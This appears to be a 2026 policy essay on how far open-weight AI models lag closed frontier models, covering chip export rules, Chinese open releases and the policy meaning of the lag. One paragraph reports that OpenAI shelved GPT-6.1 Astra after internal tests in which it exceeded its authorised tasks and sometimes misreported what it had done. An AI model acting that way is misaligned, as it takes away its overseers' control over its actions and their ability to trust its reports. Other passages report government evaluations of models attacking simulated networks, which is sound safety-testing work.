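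Several teams often find the same thing independently because they work on the same problems with similar tools. Moonshot's Kimi 1.5 came out on the same day as R1, too soon for either company to have copied the other's release. Once one of these teams publishes, the original secret loses most of its value, and Chinese developers have published such findings repeatedly. In February 2025, anyone could read DeepSeek's account of how to train a reasoning model, despite OpenAI's silence. Other groups later adopted MiniMax's published fix for numerical precision. A change in Chinese publishing habits would therefore affect followers more than another system card from OpenAI with little detail.

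### Results that don't travel

These routes work best for an idea that a person can explain in an afternoon, such as R1's central method. They work less well for much of what OpenAI lists in its European summary. A former employee can describe a collection of professional work samples but can't rebuild it from memory, and independent discovery doesn't produce another company's user records.

A long series of small improvements is also hard for other developers to copy. If a leader becomes three times as compute-efficient through 20 changes that each save about 6% of the compute, someone who learns of three of them gains only a factor of about 1.2. The changes may also depend on one another and on the leader's own hardware. A departing engineer might know only the few that he or she worked on.

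Outsiders may not know that there is a new result to reproduce. OpenAI revealed that a new kind of training existed when it announced o1, but a cheaper way to train an ordinary model is much harder to notice from outside. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it set the price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). Customers can't tell how much of that cut came from better methods rather than cheaper computing or a smaller profit margin.

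Someone who stole a model's weights would get all of these things at once, even without understanding them, because the weights contain the result of every improvement. OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of Astra and has tightened access to them, so they are harder to steal than before.

### Models that outsiders can't use

Followers can use a rival's released model as a target, comparing their own model with it on any task they like. They can also distil from it. Three models from 2026 show that withholding a model sometimes leaves at least one of these uses possible.

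In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. Developers who wanted to distil the model, by training their own on its outputs, could not buy ordinary access. Other developers still knew what performance to aim for, because the British and American testing institutes examined the model and published scores showing roughly how far ahead it was.

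OpenAI's mathematics model is harder to measure. In October the company published 722 manuscripts from it, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day after somebody found a sign error, and revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

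OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family of manuscripts answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. But another lab can't make a fair comparison by testing its own model on the same problems, because the solutions are now online and will end up in training data. It would need new problems of the same difficulty, and nobody knows how to confirm the difficulty of problems without known answers.

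An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had urged companies to disclose their prompts and computing costs. OpenAI said it used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, but it didn't disclose the prompts or the compute for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

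Published proofs can also be misleading. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof concerning another Millennium problem, Yang–Mills, but kept all 1,147 pages private while five physicists considered what to do with it.

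Followers can distill little from the mathematics model. They can train on the manuscripts and Lean proofs, but OpenAI released only abridged summaries of the reasoning, and only for 10 of the 372 families.

Withholding a model doesn't always stop others from matching its results, though. OpenAI didn't disclose the architecture, cost per problem or training data details of its 2025 Olympiad model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*. DeepSeek could still match the gold medal within months without needing access to that model, because the organisers publish the problems and mathematicians know how to mark them, which gave it a good target.

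Developers trying to reproduce GPT-6.1 Astra have almost nothing to work from. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, after internal tests in which it went beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Outsiders know that it wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs more independently, but without a public release they can't compare their own models with it.

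### The lag that nobody sees

Published lags leave out the time a developer had a model before releasing it, as happened with o3. They don't count models that are never released at all, so the published lag can look short while the actual lag grows.

Holding models back can even shorten the published lag, which is counted from release. Suppose a company announces a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower needs six months to match it. If the follower can start from the announcement alone, it finishes in July, two months after the release. If it needs the model's outputs, it can't start until May and finishes in November, six months after the release. The true lags, counted from January, are six and ten months. When an open model appears soon after a closed one, its developer may therefore have started work long before the closed model's release.

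Some waiting times are public, although they begin at different points:

| Model | Start of the clock | Release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training | March 2023 | 218 days |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | April 2025 | 117 days |
| Mythos, via its sibling Fable | Training | June 2026 | At most 114 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Latest training data, 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At most 28 days |
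| OpenAI's mathematics model | In use by 5 September 2026 | Not by 6 October 2026 | At least 31 days |

The Astra figure is for the finished model, which can't have completed training before OpenAI collected the last of its data. OpenAI had earlier versions in use before then, under restricted access, so the full wait for Astra's main abilities was probably longer than 28 days.

These waits are the best evidence for the view that commercial pressure forces companies to release models. All of them ended within about seven months, except the mathematics model's, and the recent ones were shorter than GPT-4's. GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case because OpenAI had a serious reason to hold it back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 57 days after it became public that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release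 came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and that the two companies were competing for business customers.

OpenAI had hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model in later GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. If GPT-6.2 uses that base model, shelving GPT-6.1 delayed followers' access to much of the same ability by about two months. GPT-6.2 Astra is available to paying subscribers and through the API, so followers can now test and query it within OpenAI's limits.

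But customers don't get everything the model can do. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cyber security, the top level of its own risk scale, and released it with safeguards that also block some legitimate security research. Infobae reports that OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders still offered only earlier versions. Competition for business customers gives the company much more reason to release skill at spreadsheets and code than skill at breaking into computers, which brings it more danger than revenue when released widely.

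The pressure to sell could also weaken as models become more useful to the companies that make them. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a High rating for self-improvement, a level the company compares to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer. A developer with such a model gains an advantage by keeping it from rivals for a few extra months. OpenAI still sold this one, so revenue and competition outweighed that advantage in November 2026. The mathematics model will be a harder test of the pressure to sell. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release that model responsibly but gave no date.

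## Whether Chinese and other open developers can keep up and keep releasing

A developer that has learned a leader's methods may still not release an open-weight model that matches the leader's, because it lacks the chips to train one or decides to keep the weights private. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, where American export rules restrict the supply of chips and the government has started to take an interest in who can download the models. Both constraints tightened in the autumn.

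### Where Chinese developers get their chips

Nvidia has needed an American licence to ship the H100 to China since 2022. It has also designed weaker versions for the Chinese market, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train R1. The US stopped sales of the H800 to China in late 2023, and Nvidia began selling the weaker H20 there in 2024. Many Chinese developers now combine Nvidia chips bought while they were legal with domestic processors, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. Some developers may also have banned chips. Inc. Russia reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using them.

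The biggest loophole was that Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best AI chips but seemed free to rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, as data centres there began selling computing time to customers in China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency in charge of the export rules, had advised that they didn't cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

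### The November rule

BIS (2026) announced a rule against such rentals on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies worldwide and covers chips that are already installed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

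Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is 12,000,000 / 15,800, or about 760 H100s.

That is more than the 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The H800 computes about as fast as the H100, so a Chinese developer could repeat R1's whole reasoning stage on rented chips without a licence. Training V3, the base model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take five months on 760 chips. A developer could therefore train another R1 under the rule, but 760 chips are too few to train a 2026 flagship in a reasonable time; OpenAI used over 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

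Developers will look for ways round the limit. It covers one data centre or several linked ones that share work, so a company might rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres and run separate experiments. Moving to another region won't help. Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe, but a large data centre there needs the same licence as one in Malaysia. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote training of models that then go to Chinese companies, so a developer can't simply have a foreign partner do the training.

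The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

The effect of these restrictions depends on decisions that BIS hasn't made yet. Data centres that already had Chinese customers can keep serving them until 17 February 2027, and BIS will consider their licence applications case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January. It may also be vulnerable to legal challenge, since BIS had earlier supported a bill that would have given it the power to control remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

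### Delays so far, and delays that people expect

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule and that Moonshot feared it soon would be. The report, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the two companies.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 | Two unnamed people |
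| Defences against distillation were part of the reason | One unnamed person |
| Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia | The Information; Moonshot declined to comment |
| GLM-5.5 will slip to early 2027 or later | One person's view of what the chip rule could do |
| Moonshot's major releases will come a year or more apart, not six months | Moonshot's internal expectation if it loses all overseas computing, according to one person |
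| Kimi K4 will slip to about mid-2027 | The same person's estimate |

Only the first three rows describe things that have already happened. Tom's Hardware blamed GLM-5.5's delay on reduced access to chips, but the timing makes the November rule an unlikely cause. The model was due in the month the rule took effect, and existing rentals had another three months to run. Data centres may have turned Chinese customers away early, but Reuters' source attributed the delay so far only to the distillation defences.

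Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that losing access to closed models' outputs hurts post-training first, and therefore the updates between flagship models, while losing rented chips hurts the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's become harder to use.

If Moonshot released a major model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest flagship would on average be six months old instead of three. The average lag would then grow by about three months, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, unless updates or another developer's models came out in between. Moonshot made one such update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by giving K3 more post-training, which cut the lag to 64 days without a new base model.

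Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on foreign data centres, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built from its Ascend chips.

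### Ascend against Nvidia

Tom's Hardware compared how fast Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin R200 calculate with 4-bit numbers. Leading American companies are moving to the Rubin generation.

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion (50 for running models) | 17.5 to 25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
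| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s | About 5 times |
| Connection to other chips | 2 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s | 1.3 times |

On these figures, matching 10,000 Rubins for training would take 175,000 Ascends. The real ratio could be better or worse, since these are peak speeds, which no cluster reaches. A cluster of 175,000 chips would lose more time to faults and communication than one of 10,000.

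Huawei's Ascend compares better with older hardware. It does one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as an H100, and has nearly twice the memory. Roughly 1,000 Ascends could therefore do what 512 H800s did for R1-Zero, if the software used both equally well. Huawei's chips are good enough to reproduce the frontier results of early 2025, but frontier training runs have since become much larger.

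Software is a separate problem because most AI code assumes CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. DeepSeek has been rewriting its libraries for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western ones. He added that China's chip industry still struggles to make enough processors for training. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, although developers that have already adapted to Chinese chips will have a head start. Over time, the switch to Chinese chips could make the industry less vulnerable to foreign controls.

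Developers can also cope by designing models that need fewer chips. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai will have found a partial substitute for the hardware it can't get, though American developers could use the same idea.

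### Why companies give models away

A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a model and then publishes it needs some way to earn the money back. Most of the Chinese companies rely on selling API access. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.1. Publishing the weights advertises the service and reassures customers that they can take the model elsewhere if Moonshot raises its prices or closes. Customers who worry about sending data to China can run the model themselves. According to Inc. Russia, the chief executive of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said the company halved its AI spending after moving to Kimi and GLM.

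Some of the companies depend on this income more than others. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so a popular Qwen model brings in customers for its servers. Xiaomi makes most of its money from phones, cars and household devices and can treat its MiMo models as a way to improve them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early work. Moonshot and Z.ai have no such parent and need their models to make money.

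Moonshot, at least, has found investors. The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had completed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and was aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027. This counts against Lambert's prediction that Chinese open-weight developers would run into funding trouble from late 2026, though one company's funding round doesn't refute it. But shareholders may be less willing than founders to keep giving the main product away.

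A developer that releases a model's weights risks another company downloading them, renting servers and selling the same model more cheaply. Moonshot's licence addresses this by requiring any company that offers K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Anyone else can use, change and redistribute the model, though very large products must display its name. In August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba was planning to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from its next open-weight Qwen.

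Terms like these make weight releases less open but easier to sustain. They don't affect the lag, since researchers and small companies can still download the model on the day it is released.

China's government has its own reasons to encourage open releases. A country whose public services run on Qwen, for example, has an incentive to stay on good terms with Beijing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out that other countries now build on Chinese weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, which could spread Chinese models further.

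### What it takes to run one

The hardware needed to run these models also protects their developers' income. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In K3.1 Pro, which is the same size, only 104 billion of them are active for any one token, so the computation per token is modest. But different tokens use different parameters, and all of them have to be in memory at once. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, about four and a half bits per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes

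1,560 / 80 = 19.5

or 20 chips, which means three standard eight-chip servers. A working service also needs memory for every conversation in progress, and these can run to a million tokens each. That helps explain why Mozilla suggested at least 64 chips for K3.

At $2 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $1.1 million a year. The same money would buy 112 billion output tokens from Moonshot's API, or about 300 million a day, ignoring the charge for input. A company that uses much less than that will save money by paying Moonshot or another host. Those that run K3.1 Pro themselves will mostly be very large users, or organisations that can't send their data to an outside provider.

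Ordinary users can run much smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a good gaming graphics card. It scored 20 on the Intelligence Index in late November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

Hardware is a smaller barrier to misuse than it seems, because a criminal group or a foreign agency can rent 64 chips for a few days at about $3,000 a day. It is a bigger barrier for researchers who want to reproduce or extend a result, because training a model of this size takes considerably more memory than running it. In January 2025, a university group with a single server could work on R1's distilled versions within days, but nobody has an equally easy way to study K3.

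### Signs of closing

R1's weights came out on the day DeepSeek launched it. The large Chinese models of 2026 have usually reached paying customers first.

| Model | Launch | Weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Same day | None |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Planned for 27 July | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | Promised for the following week | 7 to 13 days |
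| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 12 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | None announced | Still closed |

(The Qwen3.8-Max dates come from Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*.)

A delay of under two weeks lets the developer make some sales before other hosts can compete, but adds little to a lag of several months. Qwen4-Max is a more serious case. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as its predecessor, and customers can use it only through Alibaba's own services (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba has promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models, but TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) found no sizes, licence or date in the announcement.

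This may not be much of a change. Alibaba also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing smaller models, so the planned release of Qwen3.8-Max's weights was more of an exception. The company has not used its control to charge more, either. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than overseas customers paid for Qwen3.8-Max.

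Losing Qwen4-Max also did little harm to the open frontier. On Alibaba's own charts, it scored 75.7 on a coding test called DeepSWE, against 75.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against Kimi's 67.2. The lag depends on the best model anyone publishes, so it doesn't grow when one company stops publishing, as long as a rival of similar strength continues. It would grow if Moonshot stopped too, and a cause that affected all the Chinese developers at once would lengthen it most.

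In cyber security, open models may trail partly by choice, because developers have begun to publish models that they have deliberately made worse at attacking computers. Moonshot removed cyber-attack material from K3.1 Pro's training data, and says the published model solves 81% of the problems on a hard security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Alibaba have done something similar, and that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in, but they need suitable data and enough hardware. A longer lag in this field wouldn't mean that the developers of open models had become less able.

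### What Beijing has proposed

By early July, Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 17 July, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a speech in Shanghai. Many people took this as a promise that Chinese developers would keep releasing open models, but Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness with the security and control that Xi called for in the next part of the speech.

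A draft followed on 16 October. The commerce and science ministries proposed to require an export licence for the weights, source code and architecture of a model that meets any of these tests, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities

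(Bloomberg's report of the draft, carried in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), joined the size test to another about sensitive training data, which would catch fewer models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reads it as Akin does.)

The size test would matter most for now. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations only after

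10²⁶ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴

or 160 trillion tokens, over ten times what DeepSeek used for V3. But Kimi's 2.8 trillion parameters put it well over the two-trillion limit, as would the roughly three trillion planned for GLM-5.5. GLM-5.4 would escape on size, though it could still be caught by the top-ten test.

The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release, so it doesn't cover the weights of K3. The ministry also plans automatic licences for open-source technology, so on paper Moonshot could go on publishing. But a developer that sells access only through an API needs no licence at all, which makes staying closed simpler. Alibaba chose that route for a model above the size limit a month after the draft appeared. The timing suggests the draft may have influenced the decision, but Alibaba hasn't given it as a reason, and keeping a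 flagship closed makes commercial sense anyway.

One part of the plan is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad. Inc. Russia couldn't establish whether this applied to K3.1 Pro's weights, and Moonshot published them 19 days later anyway. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal on 3 December. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply but isn't doing so now. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far. An automatic licence is little burden to a developer, but the government can stop making it automatic at any time.

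### Open developers outside China

If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the loss would be gradual. Nobody can recall the models already on the internet, and K3.1 Pro would remain the best open model until somebody else published a better one.

Amazon's Ergo is the closest to the frontier among open models from outside China. On 3 December it was 177 days behind the best closed models, compared with 93 for China's K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese models, the open lag would therefore have roughly doubled, from three months to six, which is still within the range that open models have shown since 2025.

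American developers don't face the chip rules, so whether they release open models depends on whether they want to. Amazon and Nvidia have the most dependable motive. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells the chips, so both gain when thousands of companies run their own models instead of buying from OpenAI, and a model they give away can still pay for itself. But Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic, whose closed models bring Amazon's cloud a great deal of business, so it may not want to give away a competing model.

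Other Western developers are further from the frontier or work at a smaller scale. Meta had the best open-weight model in July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, but Chinese developers overtook it within months. Meta still publishes weights, but its latest open model, Muse Glimmer, ranks below Ergo. France's Mistral hasn't displaced Kimi at the top with Mistral Large 4. In November, the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which matched Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on the Intelligence Index at 20 points. Western companies are therefore already competitive in models that run on a single machine. Google used to be strong there too, but Tom's Hardware noted that it had published nothing in its open Gemma series since April.

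Ai2's models are the ones that others can fully reproduce, but Ai2 could not train a base model of Kimi's size on a budget like the one for Olmo 3, which was about $2.75 million.

Several of these developers also depend on Chinese work. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-3 from a base model by Z.ai, and Western laboratories read the papers that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish. If Chinese releases ended, the developers that replaced them would have to do more of their own pretraining and experiments, so Ergo's successors might fall further behind than Ergo is today. There would also be fewer open developers. A dozen or so companies in China and the West now publish capable models, so any one of them could stop without much effect on the open-weight lag. If Amazon were the only open developer near the frontier, the lag would depend on whether it thought releasing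 models was good for its cloud business.

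## What a short or a long lag means for policy

Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it, ban those who misuse it or take it back. Anyone with suitable hardware can also train away its refusals. For a dangerous ability, the lag is therefore roughly the time everyone else has to prepare, and a government that expects three months of warning should plan differently from one that expects two years.

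### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls this period the adaptation buffer. Toner, an AI policy specialist, thinks people who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely are confusing two policy targets. One is the frontier, the most advanced systems of the day, which stay expensive and few enough to track. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, which gets cheaper every year after somebody first achieves it.

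She compares the second case to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

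Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued for planning around the spread of AI. They compare AI policy to climate policy, where governments can cut emissions or adapt to a warmer world. The AI equivalent of cutting emissions is controlling which abilities developers create and who gets them. Adapting means assuming an ability will spread and reducing the harm it does.

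A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the lag. Let L be the lag, k the time before defenders learn of a new ability, and W the time they then need to protect themselves. They are exposed for

E = W − (L − k)

months, or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose that protection takes a year and defenders find out after one month. A lag of three months leaves them exposed for ten months and a lag of nine months for four. With a lag of two years, they finish in time.

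Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability somewhat, which raises L, or by forecasting dangerous abilities before they arrive, which lowers k and can make it negative. She thought this had already happened with the ability to help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of offering such help. Most of what Bernardi and colleagues recommend would reduce W or limit the damage while defenders are still exposed.

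### One simulated attack, from April to December 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the model's results on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

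The network was an easy target because it had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had left a route through. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access.

Adding AISI's measured lag of four to seven months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November for the first open-weight model to do the same. Kimi K3 did so slightly sooner. In July UK AISI / CAISI reported that the model had finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic's announcement, and TechInformed confirms that the company later released them.

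K3 was less reliable, though. It averaged 17 steps, close to the result for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five to six months before K3's weights were due. Measured by average performance, the lag was therefore within AISI's range. Ten attempts are also too few to separate the two success rates with confidence, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

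An attacker's first success probably matters more to a defender than the attacker's average success rate. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That calculation fits a simulation better than a real company, where failed attempts might alert someone.

Defenders had some help during those months. Anthropic had first given Mythos Preview to "critical industry partners", as Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* calls them. In April AISI pointed everyone else to advice on security updates, access controls and logging from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority. Moonshot filtered cyber-attack material out of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights in November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*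 notes that the filtered model still beat K3 on Moonshot's own cyber test, a result nobody has independently verified.

It is much less clear how many organisations acted on the advice. In December Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was still urging them to take unneeded services off the internet, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, without saying which models the attackers used.

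By then the leading closed models had improved further. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with no planted attack route. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

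The buffer for this ability began on 3 September, when OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight match between early January and early April 2027. An organisation that first heard about the ability on 1 December had already lost three months of the buffer and had one to four left. If the match takes 111 days, as K3's did, it will come on 23 December. AISI has warned that its measured lag doesn't predict how soon open models will reproduce the big jumps since April, so these dates could be much too early.

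### Rules that cover only the leaders

If in April 2026 a government had required only Anthropic to vet every customer who wanted help with attacks on networks, the rule would have controlled the ability for less than a month. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. By the time of the K3 test, four publicly released closed models had finished it. A rule for every American developer of closed models would have controlled the ability for less than four months.

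During that time the rule would have done some good, since closed developers can block requests and ban users. Afterwards, it would have kept imposing costs on the companies it covered and inconveniencing their honest customers, while attackers used K3 instead.

Extending the rule to every developer that reaches the same level works for a while. But Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. If the threshold stays fixed while costs fall, the rule eventually covers small companies and then private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

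A rule defined by relative performance, such as one covering the world's five most capable models, doesn't have this problem. It suits risks that arise at the frontier, such as a developer losing control of its most advanced system. Toner explicitly leaves those risks out of her argument because people have little experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves. A short lag doesn't make such a rule pointless, but it means the next developer will soon face the same danger.

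Foreign developers are the harder problem because American rules can't bind a company like Moonshot. The Jakarta Post reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a global agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. There is already some common ground. China's draft export controls from October would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The Chinese government seems to worry about the same abilities, though it has its own reasons for its rules.

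### What a long lag would cost

A longer lag gives governments more time to prepare for dangerous abilities, but it also delays the useful abilities that spread with them.

The most obvious benefit of open models is their lower price. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The saving would be the same for a hospital testing its own network as for a criminal attacking it. The hospital could also run the model without sending data to anyone, and the supplier couldn't change or withdraw the model halfway through the job. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

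Outside research also depends on the weights, because some safety research requires looking inside a model. AISI says its Model Transparency team does this kind of work. With a two-year lag, independent researchers would be studying outdated systems and might miss problems that had appeared since.

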